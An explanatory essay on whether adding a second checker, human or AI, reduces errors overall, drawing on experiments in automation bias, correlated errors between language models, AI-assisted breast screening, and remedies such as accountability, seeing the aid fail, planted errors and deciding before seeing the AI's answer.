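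The increase in bot requests is weak evidence about whether people take less care. Most of the bots followed fixed rules, such as updating outdated components, and coding agents submitted only 1.7% of all the pull requests. Developers complain about authors who submit AI-written code they cannot explain, but those authors may be relying on the agent that wrote the code rather than the AI that will review it.

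Researchers therefore can't tell from the volume of code whether authors have become careless. An author who submits twice as many pull requests, each with half as many bugs, has become more careful per request while making the same number of mistakes overall. To measure care, researchers would need to count the bugs per line in the first version an author submits, before the AI comments on it. They would also need to separate code that people wrote from code that an agent wrote, since a better agent could reduce bugs even if its user had stopped checking.

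## Does a second checker still reduce errors overall?

A second checker usually still reduces errors, even after becoming less careful. In the circuit-board experiment, the robot and a less attentive inspector would find about 98% of the defects together, while a person working alone found about 80%. Two checkers tend to miss the same difficult errors, so the benefit is often smaller than one would expect from simple arithmetic. It can disappear if the second checker undoes correct work. In large studies of breast screening, radiologists with AI found more cancers than those without it, with about as many false alarms.

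### How much a second check adds

If two people each find 70% of errors and work independently, the second finds 70% of the 30% that the first missed, so together they find 91%. A third person like them would raise the total to 97.3%. More generally, let *s* be the share of errors that the first checker finds and *d* the share of the remaining errors that the second one finds. Together they find:

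*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*

The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so *s* is 0.948. People who checked after it found an average of 3.30 of the five it missed, so *d* is 0.66. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of the same five, which would make *d* 0.846. The table assumes the inspector leaves every correct mark in place.

| | Defects found | Defects that escape, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | about 80% | about 19 |
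| Robot alone | 94.8% | 5 |
| Robot, then a person as careful as when alone | 99.2% | 0.8 |
| Robot, then a person as careful as in the experiment | 98.2% | 1.7 |

When the person checks less carefully, the share of defects that escape roughly doubles, from 0.8% to 1.8%. That is still far better than a person alone, but a manager who judged the boards safe based on a 99.2% catch rate would ship about twice as many defects as expected.

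This result depends heavily on the assumption that the inspector keeps the robot's correct marks. She adds only 3.3 defects to the robot's 91, so if she removed four correct marks, the pair would find fewer defects than the robot alone. Cymek and colleagues do not report how many correct marks people removed. If she rejected 15% of the robot's correct marks, as often as the recruiters overrode their nearly perfect AI, the pair would find only 84% of the defects.

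### When a pair does worse than one person

Suppose the robot finds a share *s* of the errors and the person finds a share *d* of those it misses. If the person would find a share *p* working alone, the pair does worse than the person alone when *d* is below (*p* − *s*) / (1 − *s*). For example, if the person finds 80% of defects alone and the robot finds half, the pair does worse only if the person finds less than 60% of the defects the robot misses. If the robot finds 70%, that threshold drops to about 33%. If the robot finds 80% or more, carelessness by the person can't make the pair do worse than the person alone, provided the person leaves the robot's correct marks in place.

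Reduced care is therefore most dangerous when the first checker is poor. This is somewhat reassuring, because people in the experiments with human partners took less care mainly when the first checker was reliable.

But *d* can be low even if the second checker is as careful as ever. Suppose the robot finds the easy half of the defects, and a person working alone finds all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. When she checks after the robot, only the hard ones are left, and with full effort she finds 60% of them. The pair finds 80%, the same as she would alone, because the robot catches nothing that she would have missed. If she makes any less effort, the pair does worse than she would have done alone.

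### Why checkers miss the same errors

Two checkers working separately can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 60% of errors are easy, and each checker finds 95% of those but only 32.5% of the rest. Each checker then finds 70% of all errors, two together find 82%, and three find 88%. If each checker instead had the same 70% chance of finding any error, two would find 91% and three would find 97.3%.

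In the mammography experiments, pairs detected close to the share of targets expected from two independent inspectors. Cymek found that pairs in the blinded experiment detected 70.9% of the targets. That is more than the 64.9% expected from two independent people who performed like the solo inspectors, because both the first and second inspectors happened to do better than the solo inspectors. Based on their own detection rates, independence would predict 72.6%, slightly more than they achieved. In the final block of the nonblinded experiment, pairs detected 67.3%, slightly more than the 63.3% predicted by the same calculation. The targets were letters hidden in noise, which may vary less in difficulty than real tumours or software bugs.

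With real cancers, the overlap appears to be larger. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a commercial AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. An AI that flags nearly all the cancers human readers find may therefore flag less than half of those they miss. Often the missed cancer is not visible to a second reader either. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers, and 69% showed no visible sign of cancer even in retrospect.

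### Do AI systems share blind spots?

An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Some agreement above 33% is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another than their accuracy suggests.

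The overlap can be large enough that a vote is less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

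A second checker can still reduce errors when it shares some of the first checker's mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Taking the majority answer from groups of three programs still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131, but the average would have been below one if the failures had been independent.

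Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

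These studies compare programs or answers, but a model that tends to make a mistake may still recognise it when reviewing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved to be insecure. The models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. This result may overstate their ability to review code, because the researchers asked specifically about security and every sample was vulnerable, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored perfectly.

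In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested review more directly, with 150 errors planted in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. They would have found 64% if their misses had been independent. The second model may have helped because it was different or because it was a better reviewer. Two reviews by the second model alone found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant.

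A clean report from an AI reviewer is weaker evidence that code is correct if the same model, or a similar one, wrote it. The remaining errors are likely to be ones that both models tend to miss, and a human reviewer is more useful if they tend to miss different ones.

### Can an extra check make things worse?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site could make it less secure. A new guard might secretly work with thieves. If each guard has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five guards and 10% with ten. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to be watching, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

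Shirking (a form of social loafing) and taking more risks (risk compensation) can both reduce the benefit of an extra check, but they increase errors overall only when they are severe. Research on car safety and human double checks seldom found effects that large. Sagan showed that redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does.

A disloyal guard causes new harm instead of just failing to prevent it, and one insider may be enough for a theft. A careless inspector who only adds marks can't create a defect, so the argument about guards applies more closely to a checker who can change the work.

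In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had a model review each solution and submit a final version without running the code. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that passed all the tests rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviewer fixed three faulty programs but broke 13 working ones. When the first version is already good, a reviewer has few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones. The same is true of an inspector who can remove a robot's marks.

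### What happened in breast screening

Breast screening is a good test of whether a second checker reduces errors overall because researchers can count the cancers that readers miss. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram, sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for cancers found at screening and for workload come from an earlier analysis, as summarised in an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

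| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial is strong evidence that an AI can replace the second radiologist on most mammograms without more cancers being missed. It doesn't show that the remaining radiologist stayed as careful, because a good AI could have made up for the radiologist being somewhat less careful.

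The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also does not establish that women benefited. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

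England launched a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the trial follows them for long enough, it could help settle whether interval cancers fall.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in Germany whose mammograms were each read by two radiologists. Radiologists could use optional software that tagged some mammograms as normal and alerted them if they were about to clear a suspicious one. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. They recalled about the same share of each group for further tests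 (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000).

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. That may be sensible, since the tagged ones were probably easier. The AI also classified the mammograms in the comparison group, where nobody saw the tags, which allows a rough estimate of *d*. Among mammograms the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the software (20 in 154,891) and 0.23 per 1,000 when neither did (25 in 107,164).

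A tag that made radiologists less careful would produce such a gap. But the gap is only borderline significant, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed. If reduced care explains the whole gap, the tags led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have caught some of those anyway, but the alerts probably still added many more diagnoses than the tags prevented.

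## What keeps people checking carefully?

People catch more of a machine's mistakes if they have seen it fail before, or if someone has explained the mistakes people tend to make with such machines. Telling people to check has done little. Holding them accountable, or having them decide before they see an AI's answer, has worked in some experiments but not in others. Most of this evidence comes from experiments with simulated aids, and few have used recent AI systems.

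### How much could a remedy gain?

A remedy can only prevent the errors that people make because they rely on the machine. In the first experiment of her NASA report, Skitka gave 80 students the simulated flying task that she later used to compare solo pilots with crews, and half of the students had the automated aid. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. But across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and students without it to 83.7.

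Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Perfect checking would have prevented about six of their 11 errors.

Getting people to check AI more carefully often brings only a small gain. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and over-reliance on it caused almost half of the remaining mistakes. Eliminating over-reliance would therefore have prevented fewer than two mistakes per 100 scans.

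With the invented costs used earlier for the circuit boards, the extra defects that people missed when they searched after the robot cost 9.3 in total, and searching all the boards costs 320. Even a remedy that worked perfectly would therefore cost more than it saved if it raised the cost of searching by more than 3%.

### Answering for the result

An inspector who has to answer for her own results has a reason to search even if the factory would do almost as well without her. Feedback on individual monitoring had this effect in Cymek's 2018 experiments with human partners.

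The results with automated aids are mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied accountability in a flight simulation in 2000. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, reports that people in such a simulation were less likely to over-rely on automation when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What people are accountable for probably matters, since someone judged on speed has a reason to check less.

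*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless they were held accountable. This suggests accountability made them catch more of the aid's mistakes. Accountable students could instead have done worse with the more reliable aid, which would also remove the difference, but that seems less likely.

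But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in an earlier study, making them accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots answer for their flying every day, so being held accountable by an experimenter may have added little. The pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may have been more likely to feel accountable.

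Reminding people that they are responsible may be less effective than holding them accountable. In a hiring experiment described by BrainFacts, telling people that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. Such a reminder doesn't make anyone's individual work easier to identify or judge.

Accountability can also slow people down without an obvious benefit. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and half expected to have to justify their strategy. That half took more time and shared more with the agent. Sharing more may be good teamwork, but it isn't evidence that they caught more mistakes.

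If the penalty for a missed error is too high, people will check more than is worthwhile. Once the circuit-board robot had checked a board, searching it again was worth 0.125 to the factory and cost the inspector 1. Suppose she is reprimanded for each defect that escapes, and would pay 100 to avoid a reprimand. The search is then worth 1.25 to her, so she searches every board, even though each search costs eight times what it saves the factory.

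AI now writes most of the code at AI companies. To keep these companies accountable, Bodkin and colleagues have proposed that independent auditors choose a piece of research or software and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. Those people would need to thoroughly understand its design and behaviour, but would not have to explain the inner workings of an AI model. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they fixed the problem, and repeated failures would block releases.

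The researchers expect people to keep up with what their AI systems produce if they might be audited, but nobody has tested this yet. The audits would judge the team as a whole, and a team would pass if somebody in it understood each important part. Each member could therefore leave the reading to a colleague, so the audits might create some of the loafing they are meant to prevent. Auditors could avoid this by choosing at random who has to answer.

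### Seeing the machine fail

People who have only seen a machine succeed tend to underestimate how often it fails. Seeing it fail during training can correct that belief, as in the simulated spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues. People who had seen the aid miss faults were much less likely to overlook the next one. Each group had only about ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

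In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment with the same kind of simulation. They told 88 engineering students to always cross-check the aid's diagnoses. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. For half the students, it had also given a wrong diagnosis at the start.

| | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |
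| Relevant readings checked (longer sessions only) | 92.0% | 97.4% |

Seeing the earlier failure improved students' detection without making their checks detectably longer. They may have paid more attention to what they looked at. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had already opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong, so more checking would not have helped them. Four of those five seemed barely aware of what they had seen.

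The effect also seemed to last. Only two of the 22 students who then saw 20 correct diagnoses in a row followed the wrong one that came next, compared with none of the 22 who saw only five. These numbers are too small to show whether the benefit was fading.

People seem to learn only about the kind of failure they have seen, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of each of an aid's main functions. This is feasible for an aid with two functions but harder for a language model, which can make many kinds of mistakes.

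A vivid failure can also make people too suspicious. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who saw an early failure regained some trust as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but never trusted it as much as the others had. Their caution may have been sensible for an aid that was wrong twice in 22 diagnoses, but it would be less sensible for a machine that failed once in 10,000 cases if the trainer had searched for that failure to show them. AI systems also improve quickly, so a developer who learned to distrust one model may spend too long checking its successor.

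Explaining the problem has also had some success. In her study of solo pilots and crews, Skitka told some of the 144 students that they could verify the aid's instructions, and told others that they had to. A third group also heard that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and learned what mistakes result and how to prevent them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
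| Can verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with the typical mistakes explained | 2.59 |

The explanation helped significantly, but the order to verify did not, and neither did showing half the students the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction. None of these measures reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid was silent. An instruction gives people a definite moment to check, but to catch an unannounced event they have to keep looking all the time.

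An explanation takes a few minutes, so it could be worthwhile even for a modest gain. But people still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions, and neither this training nor the training with failures was tested on a current AI system.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A person who has to decide before seeing the AI's answer can't use that answer as a reason to skip the work. This puts her in much the same position as a blinded second checker, and blinded checkers of human work showed no sign of reducing their effort. She also has her own answer to compare with the AI's.

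In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong about a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it. The researchers call these three methods "cognitive forcing" and analysed them together. The final analysis included 199 people.

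| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (calculated from the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people chose correctly more than three times as often with forcing, though still much less often than people without an AI. But forcing made no significant difference overall. People seem to have rejected more of the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice.

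Whether forcing helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. If forcing raises people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by five when the AI is right, it breaks even when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people responded in the same way, forcing would lower accuracy by about four points. These figures are rough because the five-point loss could be partly chance and people might learn to trust a better AI more.

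The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait. People also rated the systems with forcing as more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. *Is That Clear?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that making people deliberate can reduce over-reliance but leads to less favourable ratings. Firms that choose tools by user satisfaction may therefore reject tools that keep people careful.

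In a trial with a real language model, deciding before consulting the AI had no clear advantage. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use the AI from the start, while others wrote their own answers first.

| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

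Neither difference was significant. However, doctors who used the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a significant difference. Doctors who went first averaged 75% before they consulted the AI, while the AI scored nearly 90% by itself. Because the AI did so much better than they did, these doctors may have lost more by sticking to their first answers than they gained by thinking independently. The scores do not show how often either group caught the AI's mistakes.

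The doctors who went first also pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but they saw signs in the transcripts that the answers influenced it. Getting two independent opinions also requires hiding the doctor's answer from the AI.

Developers may not want to review code before the AI does, either. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten people at WirelessCar, a Swedish automotive software company, each reviewed two pull requests. For one, an AI summarised the change and pointed out possible problems before the person began, and for the other, it responded only when asked. The researchers designed the second version partly so reviewers would not depend on the AI's hints and overlook the rest of the code.

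Participants generally preferred to have the AI review first, especially for large pull requests or unfamiliar code, where they may be least able to notice what it missed. But the researchers did not measure how many problems people found, so the study shows developers' preferences and not what keeps them careful. An AI that responds on request also doesn't force reviewers to think first, since they can ask for help immediately.

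### Planting errors

Airport security uses threat image projection to keep screeners alert. The system inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags, and tells the screener afterwards that the threat was fictional. This makes threats less rare, which should help because people tend to miss rare targets. The system also records how many planted threats each screener finds, so supervisors can judge individual work.

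A factory could also plant defects that a robot has supposedly missed and count how many an inspector finds. If she finds 30 out of 50, she probably finds between 46% and 74% of defects like them. This is a much better measure of care than the time she takes. But if the planted defects are easier to see than the ones the robot really misses, the test will make her look more careful than she is.

Planted errors can also cause too many false alarms. In the earlier example, where a faint line appears on 90% of cracked boards and 5% of sound ones, the inspector could reasonably ignore the line because only 1.6% of boards were cracked. If planted cracks raise that share to 10%, a board with a line has a 67% chance of being cracked, so she starts to mark every board with a line. Among 1,000 real boards, she would then catch 14 of the 16 cracks but wrongly mark 49 sound boards. Marking every board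 with a line is worthwhile only if a missed crack does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Real bombs are so rare that it is difficult to show that planted threats help screeners find them. In work with AI, researchers have planted errors mainly to measure how carefully people check. The study in which Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into coding sessions, for example, did not test whether people became more careful afterward. A software team that planted bugs would also need a reliable way to remove them, because any that reviewers missed could end up in the product.

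### Checking different things

If a person and a machine check different things, both are needed. Having separate parts to check kept people attentive in Harkins and Petty's experiment with the divided television screen, but there is little direct evidence on whether it does the same when people work with machines. Manzey and colleagues studied how the effects of an aid depend on how much of a task it takes over, not whether people search harder when they have their own part to check.

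The drawback of dividing the checks is that nothing is checked twice, but fewer defects can still escape. Suppose 100 boards contain 50 bad solder joints and 50 wrong components. The robot finds 95% of the bad joints but only 20% of the wrong components. The inspector finds 80% of either type when she is careful, but only 50% of the remaining defects when she checks after the robot. If both check everything, about 21 defects escape. If the robot checks only the joints and the inspector carefully checks only the components, 12 or 13 escape.

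Now suppose the robot improves and finds 95% of the wrong components too. If both check everything, only two or three defects escape, even though the inspector is still careless. If they divide the work, 12 or 13 still escape. Dividing the work therefore makes sense only where the machine is poor at the person's share.

Another option is to divide the cases by risk, as in the MASAI trial, where only the riskiest mammograms went to two radiologists. This arrangement worked with a real AI, but the trial did not measure how carefully the radiologists searched.

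### Changing what people see

An interface can make an AI's mistakes easier to notice, as the highlighted routes did in the hardest mazes, but more information is not always enough. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's bad advice 60.6% of the time when the aid was more transparent and 51.3% when it was less transparent. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that transparency reduced bad decisions by more than about eight percentage points.

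In the hiring experiment described by BrainFacts, it helped to show people ratings of each candidate on several factors instead of a single score. A recruiter can compare each rating with the application, whereas a single score gives her nothing specific to check.

An AI's position on the screen may also matter. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, 18 pairs of people held discussions by video call with a generative AI agent that could speak. In one version, the agent sat at the table and could join in at any time. In another, it sat to one side until someone invited it to speak. In the third, each person had to go to a private room to consult it.

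When the AI agent was present in the shared space, pairs cooperated more and evaluated its contributions more critically. But they also felt social pressure to engage with it, which gave it more chances to influence them. When they consulted it privately, each person could filter what reached the discussion. They tended to use it to support their own side, and did not notice it persuading them because it seemed to agree with them.

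This study, one of the few to use a recent AI system, suggests that people may question an AI more when someone else can hear what it tells them. However, being critical in a discussion is different from searching for a defect, and the study's questionnaire on responsibility gave mixed results.
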